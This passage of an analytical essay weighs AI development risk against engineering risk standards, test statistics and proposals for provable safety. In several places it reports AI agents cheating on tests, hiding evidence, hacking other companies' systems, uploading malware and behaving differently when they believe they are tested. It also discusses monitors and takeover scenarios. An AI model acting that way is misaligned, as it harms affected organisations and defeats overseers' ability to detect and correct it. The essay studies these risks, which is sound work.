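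Models can behave worse when they believe they are being tested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in a test and cheated partly for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded real malware because it wrongly thought it was in a simulation. OpenAI also found that models could be more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. Test results may therefore exaggerate the danger in ordinary use as well as hide it, so developers need evidence from actual work, where a model's actions have real consequences.

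### Larger and larger bombs

In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Byrnes rejects an argument that supporters of gradual development could still make, that surprises should stay manageable because each model is only a little stronger than the last. If physicists worried that a bomb of a certain size might ignite the atmosphere, he writes, testing one a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful, and so on, would not help. Each success would show only that the atmosphere survives a bomb of that size, not that it would survive the next, and after the first failure there would be no chance to try again.

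For Byrnes, the corresponding step in AI comes when systems first get a real chance to take power, and he says nobody can safely rehearse it. He imagines millions of very fast, brilliant AIs that learn from experience for what seems to them like centuries, invent new technologies and coordinate with one another. His argument is largely the same whether developers reach those conditions in one leap or 50 small steps.

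The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because weaker AI systems have given many signs of trouble, while a small bomb gives no visible sign that a larger one will set the air on fire. The Hugging Face agents cooperated, hid evidence and broke into other companies' computers but could not do anything irreversible, so developers can study those tendencies now.

But his point about success still holds. A hundred models that do not try to seize power are weak evidence about a model that could succeed, unless developers also understand why the hundred behaved well. Developers have no equivalent of the theory that Fermi relied on, and the stronger systems may not be the same kind of machine as the weaker ones. One of Byrnes's readers expects companies to ask language models to invent more efficient kinds of AI, which might not reason in human language at all. If they did not, chain-of-thought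 monitoring, one of the main lessons of 2026, would be of little use.

### The climber and the chalk

If small failures are so instructive, a safeguard that prevents them might do harm. In *AI Safety*, Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne take this thought much further. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't stop her from falling, but it will let her climb higher first, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a fatal accident.

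They apply the same reasoning to AI, with four premises:

- A safety failure will happen eventually. They suggest counting only events that directly kill 10,000 people or more.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
- Safeguards raise the expected power of AI at the time of its first failure.
- People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

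Together these premises imply that people should not make AI safer. The three philosophers say the reasoning appears sound but the conclusion is highly implausible, and they ask which premise to reject. They do not extend the argument to all safety measures. Sterilising a scalpel, for instance, doesn't make scalpels more dangerous over time.

An optimist would deny that failure is certain. Suppose the chance of a failure is 10% this year and safeguards cut it by two-thirds each year after that. The chance of ever having a failure is then at most 15%. The argument that failure is certain holds only if the yearly chance stops falling.

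Cappelen and colleagues argue that every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices, which limits how reliable it can be. OpenAI's failure to act on what its staff saw in May is an example. They also argue that near-perfect safety requires precise control, while a powerful system can do damage almost at random. They add that if developers use AI itself to improve safety, its ability to harm people may at times exceed its ability to protect them, and one such period could be enough for a disaster.

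These are good reasons to doubt that the risk will ever reach zero, but they don't show that a disaster will come soon. If the chance of failure settled at 0.1% a year, the cumulative chance would take almost 700 years to reach 50%. People might reasonably accept that risk for AI's benefits in the meantime, a reply the three philosophers also consider. The argument is more worrying at 5% a year, because the cumulative chance would reach 50% in about 14 years.

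Another reply accepts that failures will happen and tries to limit the damage. This works for a fraud or a cyberattack, but more severe failures need stronger safeguards. A third reply is that a more serious first failure may teach people more. But a failure that kills 10,000 people is a grim way to learn, and the lesson is of no use if the failure is irreversible.

The argument is right that there is a real danger in safeguards that work silently. If OpenAI had run its July tests with the protections it gives its customers, the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have happened. The company might then have trained a stronger model without discovering how readily its agents would work together to break into other systems. But the remedy is to record what the safeguards stop. If a monitor blocks an attack and alerts someone, developers can learn much of the same lesson without anyone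 being harmed, provided they investigate the alert as seriously as they would a real attack.

### Observations that would favour each side

A fall in reported incidents could mean either that models behave better or that they hide their misbehaviour better. To tell which, a developer needs to know how much its monitors miss. Outsiders could plant 100 realistic examples of misbehaviour among ordinary transcripts. If the monitors caught 90 of them and also found nine real incidents, they probably missed about one more, assuming the real incidents were no harder to spot than the planted ones.

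The case for improving safety while building would be much stronger if monitors built after July caught the next incident within hours, especially an unfamiliar one. It would also be stronger if misbehaviour in real work fell from one model to the next while capabilities rose, or if researchers studied a weak model and correctly predicted how a much more capable one would go wrong.

The case for settling safety design first would be stronger if developers kept learning of serious incidents from victims, or only months after they happened. It would be stronger still if a behaviour that training seemed to have removed came back in a subtler form, or if agents began falsifying records to deceive human investigators rather than an automatic scorer.

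## Whether AI risk can be traded off like other engineering risks

Developers have to decide whether to build the next model before all of that evidence comes in. Engineers in other fields also go ahead while some risk remains, and they have established ways of weighing it against cost. Many supporters of AI development ask why anyone should hold AI to a stricter standard than cars, medicines or electricity. There is no good reason to apply a stricter standard to most of the harm AI does, but irreversible failures are harder to weigh with the usual methods.

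### How regulators weigh lives against money

Money spent on one safety measure can't pay for another, so governments put a value on preventing a death. They usually start from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends wider use of such values to make decisions more consistent, which would mean more spending on safety in some areas and less in others.

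British law weights this calculation towards safety. Employers must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". In a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal ruled that an employer can leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has no formula for "grossly", but its guidance gives rules of thumb. For risks to workers, inspectors accept that a precaution is unreasonable if it costs more than three times its benefit. For risks to the public, the factor is two when the risk is low and ten when it is high.

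Suppose a machine guard would cut the chance of death for each of ten workers from 1 in 5,000 a year to 1 in 10,000. Over 20 years it would prevent 0.02 deaths on average. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £40,000. An employer required to spend up to three times the benefit must fit the guard unless it costs more than £120,000. Employers can't rely on such sums alone. Under HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, they can't use the sums to avoid established good practice unless their alternative is clearly at least as effective.

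Safety regulators also limit how much risk benefits can justify. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats a risk above a certain level as unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. Below a much lower level, the risk is "broadly acceptable". People may tolerate a risk between these levels for the sake of a benefit if it has been properly assessed, made as low as reasonably practicable and kept under review. Aviation and nuclear regulators have numerical targets too.

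| Field | What the figure covers | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Large airliners | Each kind of system failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | At most 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| American reactors | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
| American reactors | A large, early release of radioactive material | 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year |
| British workers | Death of an individual | Unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 a year |
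| British public | Death of an individual from a risk that others impose | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year |
| British workers and public | Death of an individual | Broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year |

The aviation figure of one in a billion was derived from the accident record. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that faults in aircraft systems caused about four accidents in every 10 million flight hours, and regulators aimed for fewer than one. They assumed that an airliner had about 100 kinds of failure that could cause a fatal accident, and *AMJ 25.1309*, a guidance text for certifying large aircraft, divides the target equally among them. This gives each kind of failure a limit of one in a billion per flight hour, based on a modest improvement on past performance and a round guess at the number of such failures.

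The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took longer to choose its figures. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, regulators had no method for calculating the risk from a commercial reactor before 1975, so they judged reactors safe enough without putting a number on the risk. In 1980 an advisory committee proposed a goal of less than one large-scale fuel melt in 10,000 reactor-years. NRC staff later used the two reactor figures in the table when examining proposed changes to individual plants (NRC, 1997). If each of the world's 440 or so reactors only just met the first of those figures, one would suffer core damage about every 23 years on average.

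HSE describes its limits as guidelines that call for common sense. Most British industries do much better than the limits require. In 1999–2000, for example, about 1 construction worker in 21,000 died at work. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, the safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues complain that people often misuse such targets.

### The case for treating AI the same way

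The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) puts the risk of death from electricity in Britain at around one in a million per person per year. It adds that electricity saves many more lives than that, for example by heating homes and running life-support machines. A government that insisted on zero risk would have denied people those benefits. Supporters of AI development argue that every useful technology kills some people, that nobody can reduce the risk to zero, and that delay also causes deaths.

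This is a good argument about ordinary AI failures. Suppose hospital software misses 2 cancers in every 1,000 scans, while doctors working alone miss 4. A hospital that waited for perfect software would miss twice as many cancers in the meantime. If the software turned out to be worse than expected, the hospital could stop using it.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to extinction. He imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone each year that people use it. He says he made up the risk figure.

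Jones values a year of life in the United States at about six times what an average person consumes in a year. If using the AI for a year carries a 1% chance of extinction, the expected loss is equivalent to 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so the risk is worth taking. If the chance of extinction is 2% a year, the expected loss is 12%, and people should switch the AI off at once.

As people get richer, they value extra life more relative to extra money. If the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, they should stop using it when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to them. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to their wellbeing, they should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If wellbeing instead approaches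 a ceiling, as economists often assume, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and have accepted a 4% risk.

In a second model, Jones treats extinction as a one-time risk that people take when they adopt the AI. With the same ceiling on wellbeing, they should accept a risk of up to about 5% for fast growth, and only about 7% even for infinite wealth. But if the AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years instead of 100, they should accept up to 29%, because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra money does.

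These results depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can check. Raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% changes the best policy from 40 years of use to none. Jones also leaves out safety research that might lower the risk during a delay. He treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same chance of dying either way. He acknowledges that many people would see a difference and accept less risk.

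Jones's figures can also support spending far more on safety, so cost-benefit reasoning does not automatically favour going faster. Someone who values their life at $10 million, the American figure Jones uses, should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. That is two and a half times the average annual consumption of about $40,000. Jones's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), list a follow-up paper on how much to spend on reducing the risk.

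### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote an influential 2014 book on the dangers of superintelligence, weighs the lives it might end against the lives it might save, and largely leaves money out. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that building a superintelligence is more like surgery for a fatal heart condition than like Russian roulette, because the patient may die from the operation but will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing.

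In his simplest calculation, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. After a successful launch, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and could expect to live another 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

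Bostrom then allows for a delay while researchers make the launch safer. If the risk starts at 50% and safety work cuts it by 10% of its current level each year, the best time to launch under his formula is after about nine years, when the risk is about 19%. Waiting another year would lower the risk by roughly 2 percentage points, but about 2% of people would die that year who would otherwise have survived the launch. If safety work cut the risk by only 1% of its current level each year, the best choice under the formula would be to launch immediately at 50%, because waiting would reduce the risk so little.

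The argument depends mostly on four assumptions. Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that success would bring long, healthy lives, and in the simple version he values a year of life in the distant future as highly as next year. He also assumes that people know roughly how risky the launch is and how fast the risk is falling.

He relaxes some of these assumptions in later versions. Giving less weight to the distant future usually lengthens the wait, though not if life after the launch would be much better than life now. Counting each extra year as worth less than the one before also favours more caution. Another version adds safety tests, but they only separate terrible systems from those that are not obviously terrible, and usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

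Bostrom advises nearly the opposite of settling safety design first. He expects safety research to go fastest once a powerful system exists and researchers can study it directly. He would therefore move quickly until developers have such a system, then be prepared to pause for months or a few years before using it fully. This plan depends on developers keeping control of the system during the pause, and in July 2026 OpenAI lost control of much weaker agents during a test. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as by pushing development into secret military projects.

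The mathematician Olle Häggström called Bostrom's position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In *Full speed ahead*, he objects as one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom counts. He is 58 and doubts that AI will let him reach 65. A critic in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the calculation assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems. A reply defended the focus on existing people as one part of a fuller moral view, but did not claim that it was the right view overall.

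The surgery comparison fits individuals better than humanity. Everyone alive will die without a medical breakthrough, but humanity can continue because new people are born. How much this difference matters depends on whether only existing people count, which Bostrom assumes to make the problem manageable but does not try to prove.

### What expected deaths leave out

A 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people means 8 million expected deaths. At Bostrom's rate, about that many people die of all causes in 47 days. Someone who compared only expected deaths, and who thought AI would prevent all ordinary deaths, should therefore refuse to delay AI by two months to remove that risk.

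A 1-in-1,000 chance of human extinction has an average toll of 8 million deaths. After 8 million separate deaths, nearly 8 billion people would remain to find the cause, help the families and change the rules, whereas extinction would leave nobody to do so. A regulator who approves thousands of small, independent risks can also expect the total toll to be near the average, and can tighten the rules if it isn't. The toll from an extinction risk is never near the average, because either nobody dies or everybody does.

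Someone who cares only about people now alive can answer that each of them faces the same 1-in-1,000 chance in both cases. The philosopher Derek Parfit, by contrast, argued in 1984 that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, because it would also end humanity's future.

Bostrom says in a footnote that his measure of risk could equally be the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. By his simplest calculation, a launch certain to kill 97% of people would then be just acceptable, because the surviving 3% would gain so many years of life. Few people would accept that bargain on everyone's behalf, because they would object to the unequal distribution of the gains as well as to the number of deaths.

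In 1980, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advisory committee proposed giving extra weight to large disasters by raising the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2. An accident killing 1,000 people would then count as much as about 4,000 separate deaths. Under the same rule, each death in a disaster killing 8 billion people would count almost 100 times as much as a separate death. The committee meant the rule for reactor accidents, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how much even a mild preference for avoiding large disasters would change the answer.

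HSE goes further and says that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely. Taken literally, this would rule out any technology with the slightest chance of causing extinction, and governments that keep nuclear weapons don't follow it.

HSE's limit for individual members of the public is easier to apply. A chance of extinction is also a chance of death for each person, so applying the limit doesn't require a view about future generations. A 10% chance of extinction spread over ten years is about 1% a year, a hundred times the limit. HSE estimates that a person's yearly risk of dying from any cause, averaged over a lifetime, is also about 1%. Bostrom could reply that a successful superintelligence would remove most of that ordinary risk, but HSE meant its limit to apply almost regardless of the benefits.

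### A small risk taken many times

Even if the risk from each launch is limited, the total risk can be much larger. If five companies each launch four powerful models and every launch carries an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. To keep the total below 1%, the risk per launch could be only about 0.05%.

The 18% figure depends on the risks being independent. If all 20 launches were dangerous for the same reason, such as a shared flaw in the training method, they might all succeed or all fail, and the total risk could be much closer to 1%. People who think the companies will learn from each launch would also expect later launches to be less risky.

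Aviation regulators keep small risks from adding up by limiting the total risk from an aircraft's systems and dividing that total among the possible failures. Nobody has done the same for AI. A company that judges only its own next model can truthfully say it adds little risk, even while the industry's total risk keeps growing.

### Consent, gains and insurance

A heart patient can hear the odds, ask for another opinion and refuse the operation. If it goes wrong, only the patient dies. A company that launched a superintelligence would put 8 billion people at risk without asking most of them. HSE's risk limit for the public, which covers risks that others impose on people for the benefit of society, is ten times stricter than its limit for workers.

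People could agree on the odds and still want different launch dates. Bostrom acknowledges that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so that person would lose little by waiting ten years, while many 80-year-olds would not survive the wait. Jones likewise finds that poorer people should accept more risk in return for growth, because extra money does more for them.

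Bostrom therefore argues that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members would launch powerful AI sooner. This is a fair challenge to comfortable people who would wait indefinitely. But the argument assumes that poor and sick people would get the new treatments, and Bostrom leaves aside most questions about which countries and companies would benefit.

Decision-makers may also have private reasons to hurry, such as profit or fame. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching a superintelligence against the other threats to humanity that build up during a delay. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could look like a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. In his model, people who cared only about their own survival should accept an even higher risk. If he is right, developers should not set the limit alone, even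 if they fear death as much as everyone else.

Insurance normally gives a company a reason to consider the harm it might do to others, because a more dangerous business pays higher premiums. Liability does something similar, but only up to what the company owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $10 billion, a hundredth as much. After extinction, nobody would be left to make or pay a claim. A company's cost-benefit analysis will therefore understate the largest risks unless a government makes the company count the full damage.

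### Limits proposed for AI

The usual precedent for setting a risk limit in advance is Arthur Compton's limit for the first atomic test in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the earth. The figure comes from a 1959 magazine article in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with him. By her account, the calculated chance was slightly below the limit. Some people quote the limit as one in three million, which would be nine times as strict.

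The main surviving report on the question, which physicists at Los Alamos completed in 1946, gives no such probability. The physicists argued that burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it, so the fire could not spread, but they recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. Their argument is closer to a guarantee under stated assumptions than to an estimate of the odds, so it isn't clear how Compton could have calculated his figure.

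His reported limit was stricter than a count of expected deaths would require. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone meant about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than on an average day of the Second World War. If the bomb was likely to end the war even a day sooner, expected deaths alone would have justified a higher risk.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed in 2025 that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of a very powerful AI. He hoped that if several companies agreed on a figure, governments would have the political will to adopt common safety rules. Tegmark and three of his students had studied how well weaker AI systems could oversee stronger ones in games such as debates. He put the constant above 90% for a race to build superintelligence. Estimating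 the probability of losing control from such games takes many uncertain steps, and people would still have to agree on how high a probability to tolerate.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires judgements about acceptable risk but sets no numerical limit. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring, must reduce the residual risk to a level they judge acceptable. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning those large enough to affect the EU as a whole.

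The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives these developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Those who sign it must define levels of risk in advance, based at least on what a model can do, and explain why they consider a given level acceptable. They must leave a safety margin and continue developing, selling or using the model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Because the rule covers development, it could stop a project before the model is finished. But each company proposes its own criteria, so two companies could follow the Code while tolerating very different levels of risk.

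In their 2026 review of open problems, Ziosi and colleagues identify a lack of criteria meaningfully tied to actual harm. They also criticise the growing use of "marginal risk", the risk a new model adds to a baseline. Companies variously compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own last model or a competitor's. If each of 20 successive models is only 10% riskier than the one before, every comparison looks reassuring, but the last model is almost seven times as risky as the starting point.

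Ziosi and colleagues also consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions under great uncertainty, especially when many harms are hard to quantify. One alternative they describe is to test each option against many possible futures and prefer one that does tolerably well in most. This approach has not been tried much for frontier AI.

Aviation offers a simpler precedent for risks that nobody can calculate. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* explains that regulators exempt emergency lighting and some other evacuation equipment from the usual probability targets, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to work out the odds. Regulators require particular design features or reliability tests instead. If developers cannot estimate how likely an AI system is to fail, a regulator could similarly require specific safeguards, such as outside monitoring and a tested way to shut the system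 down. These safeguards would still need evidence that they work, and nobody can test control over a superintelligence the way a manufacturer can test emergency lights.

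## What tests and proofs can establish about the odds of failure

Developers can test for some AI failures as easily as a manufacturer tests emergency lights. For example, they can send a model 10,000 dangerous requests and count how many it helps with. If it helps with none, its odds of failure might be zero or just too low to show up in 10,000 tests. A short calculation gives the highest odds reasonably compatible with that result.

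### What a run of clean tests shows

Suppose a model fails on each use with probability *p*, and no use affects another. It passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 will pass 100 tests in a row about 90% of the time, but 3,000 in a row only about 5% of the time. Passing 3,000 tests in a row is therefore fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, while passing 100 shows very little.

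The limit for any number of tests comes from setting the chance of a clean run to 5%, so that (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* clean tests, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 3/*n*, meaning that a model with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. The true rate may be much lower.

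After 10,000 tests with no failures, the limit is 3 failures in 10,000 uses. If people use the model 10 million times a day, that allows up to 3,000 failures a day. That rate may be tolerable if a failure means a bad recipe, but not if it means useful help with a biological weapon.

Halving the upper limit that tests can place on the odds of failure takes twice as many tests. The standard for some failures of airliner systems is less than one in a billion hours. To show that a machine meets it, engineers would need about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. One machine would take about 340,000 years to run that long, and 10,000 copies running together would take 34 years.

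If launching a model might cause a catastrophe, each launch counts as only one test of that risk. To show from experience alone that the chance of catastrophe is below 1% per launch, the industry would need about 300 comparable launches without one. Keeping the total risk from 20 launches under 1% would require a chance below 0.05% per launch, and showing that would take about 6,000 comparable launches without a catastrophe.

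### Why fixing the faults doesn't solve the problem

Engineers repair the faults they find, so they might hope to predict a program's final reliability from its rate of improvement. Butler and Finelli (1993) examined this idea at NASA's Langley Research Center in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a flight computer that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour mission.

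In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after its sixth. At that pace, it would have reached the required failure rate after 23 repairs. But each remaining fault shows up more rarely than the one before. Testers would need about 340,000 years on average to find the 23rd fault, even if the trend continued far beyond the range anyone had checked.

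*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) found the same diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. By the 130th failure, testers had run the system for almost 12 times as long as by the 40th, but the average time between failures had grown less than fourfold. In some large computer systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers can't be sure that a repaired program is even as reliable as before. This problem is worse for AI developers because retraining a model to remove one fault can change its behaviour elsewhere.

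Littlewood and Strigini also worked out how much confidence a clean record justifies. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for some time without failing should give it even odds of running that long again. After one month without failure, the program has only a 1-in-13 chance of lasting another year. By similar reasoning, if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If a company's methods had produced 12 models without a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe with the next would be 1 in 14, or about 7%.

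These figures show what a good record can establish by itself about the chance of failure. They are not forecasts, because hardly anyone starts with no opinion about that chance. Anyone who thinks it is one in a million must have other reasons, such as an understanding of how the system works, and the dispute is about those reasons.

One exception that favours AI is a system that rarely receives an input. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month in use, and testers can try an input every tenth of a second, they need 16 days of testing to show that it meets the same standard of reliability. AI developers can also test thousands of copies at once, so they could learn a lot about a model that makes one important decision a month, such as whether to approve a new setting for a water treatment plant. But they would need a quick way to tell right decisions from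 wrong ones, and their simulated decisions would have to resemble the real ones.

### When the tests don't match real use

The rule of three works only if the tests are a fair sample of how people will use the system. Suppose a developer's 10,000 clean tests are all short tasks, but 1 in 100 real uses lasts many hours, and the model fails in 1 in 10 of those long sessions. With 10 million uses a day, the long sessions alone produce 10,000 failures a day, more than three times the calculated limit of 3,000. Another million clean short tests would lower that limit without preventing any of those failures.

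The tests must also be independent. Ten thousand agents that share a message board, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, can all learn the same trick from one another, so in the worst case they count as a single test. Safeguards that share a flaw are not independent either.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that inputs that are hard for one programmer tend to be hard for others. Butler and Finelli warn that testers may never see such a shared failure. If it happens once in 10 million hours, testers could run the system for 100 years and probably miss it. They might then assume that the versions fail independently and conclude that the system is hundreds of times more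 reliable than it is.

An average failure rate is also a poor predictor of how often a system will fail under attack, because attackers look for requests that cause failures and can share the ones that work. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. A clean test result is even weaker evidence if the model can recognise when it is being tested.

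Littlewood and Strigini point out that aviation regulators excluded software faults from the requirement of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The regulators had found no method they trusted enough for estimating the odds of those faults, so they judged the software by how carefully engineers had developed and checked it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but includes the caveat that extreme reliability is very hard to demonstrate that way.

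### When the argument itself might be wrong

If nobody can run enough tests, scientists may be able to calculate the odds instead, as Compton's colleagues did for the atmosphere. But a calculation can contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this matters when the calculated risk is tiny. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

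P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe given that the report's argument is sound. Suppose the report puts this at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the risk is 10%. The total risk is then 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1 in 1,000, which is a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is unsound.

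Mistakes of this kind are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases, even though they know a mistake could kill someone.

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in 2000, some people feared it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%.

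The safety argument for the collider did contain a mistake. Physicists had argued partly from the fact that similar collisions happen in nature without destroying planets or stars. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. They repaired the argument and put the risk below one in a trillion a year. The mistake turned out to be harmless, but nobody noticed it until the collider had been running for five years.

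The physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned an even smaller figure for the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva, which some people feared would create a black hole. In a talk at Oxford, he gave odds below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Any physicist is more likely than that to make a mistake, so the figure can describe the risk only if the theory and the calculation are right.

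The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. Mangano and a colleague had published a good example. They argued that any black hole the collisions produced would evaporate almost at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep its electric charge, and in that case similar collisions caused by cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous black holes. If that was wrong too, the black hole would either grow too slowly to matter or be a kind that would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. In the earlier example, a second independent argument with the same 1% chance of error would cut the total risk from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000.

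Ord and colleagues considered the objection that errors could make the true risk lower as well as higher. This is true of ordinary risks, but when the estimated risk is one in a billion, almost any mistake will mean that the true risk is higher. Another objection is that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. This reply is less helpful for AI, because people have described plausible ways for disaster to follow both from building it and from holding back.

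Their argument matters most when a developer claims that a catastrophe is nearly impossible. If a company argues that its model can't take over a data centre because it lacks the skills, and there is a 5% chance that this argument is wrong, the company can't claim odds of one in a million without considering what happens if it is wrong. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report showed that such arguments can be inadequate. But allowing for a mistaken argument makes little difference to someone who already puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%.

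### What a mathematical guarantee consists of

Some researchers want to go beyond tests and informal arguments and prove that an AI system is safe. David Dalrymple and colleagues including Bengio, Russell and Tegmark set out a general plan for this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory has since brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. They expect AI to need a similar change, though engineers learned some of that theory from bridges that collapsed.

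The plan has three parts:

| Part | What it does | A weak version | A very strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the AI's outputs could affect the world | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | A model that researchers have proved consistent with the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | People's intuitions about what looks safe | A formal definition of everything people want in every situation |
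| Verifier | Establishes how well the AI meets the specification, according to the world model | A few improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

Suppose an AI steers a warehouse robot that moves at 1 metre a second. A simple circuit, separate from the AI, applies the brakes when a sensor detects someone within 2 metres, and the robot stops half a second later. The specification is that the robot must never hit anyone while it is moving. In the world model, the sensor works and people move at up to 2 metres a second in any direction.

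In the half second before the robot stops, it travels at most 0.5 metres and the person at most 1 metre. Together they close at most 1.5 metres of the 2-metre gap, so the robot always stops in time. The proof holds for any route the AI chooses, and nobody has to understand the AI, because the circuit brakes whatever the AI does. But the guarantee fails if someone runs at 4 metres a second, because they cover the whole 2 metres by the time the robot stops.

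Real proofs are much longer, but they depend on their assumptions in the same way. Suppose researchers prove that a system will stay safe for *n* steps if the world model is right, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues give the probability that the system will stay safe as at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000, that is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000. The true probability could be higher, but when the assumptions are uncertain, the proof supports only an estimate of how likely the system is to stay safe.

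Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting a system run for a limited time, then verifying it again before it continues. While it runs, a monitor should check whether the world still matches the model used to verify it. If it doesn't, a simpler backup system should take over, because just switching the system off could be dangerous, for example if it were controlling a moving car.

### Whether the guarantee would cover the real world

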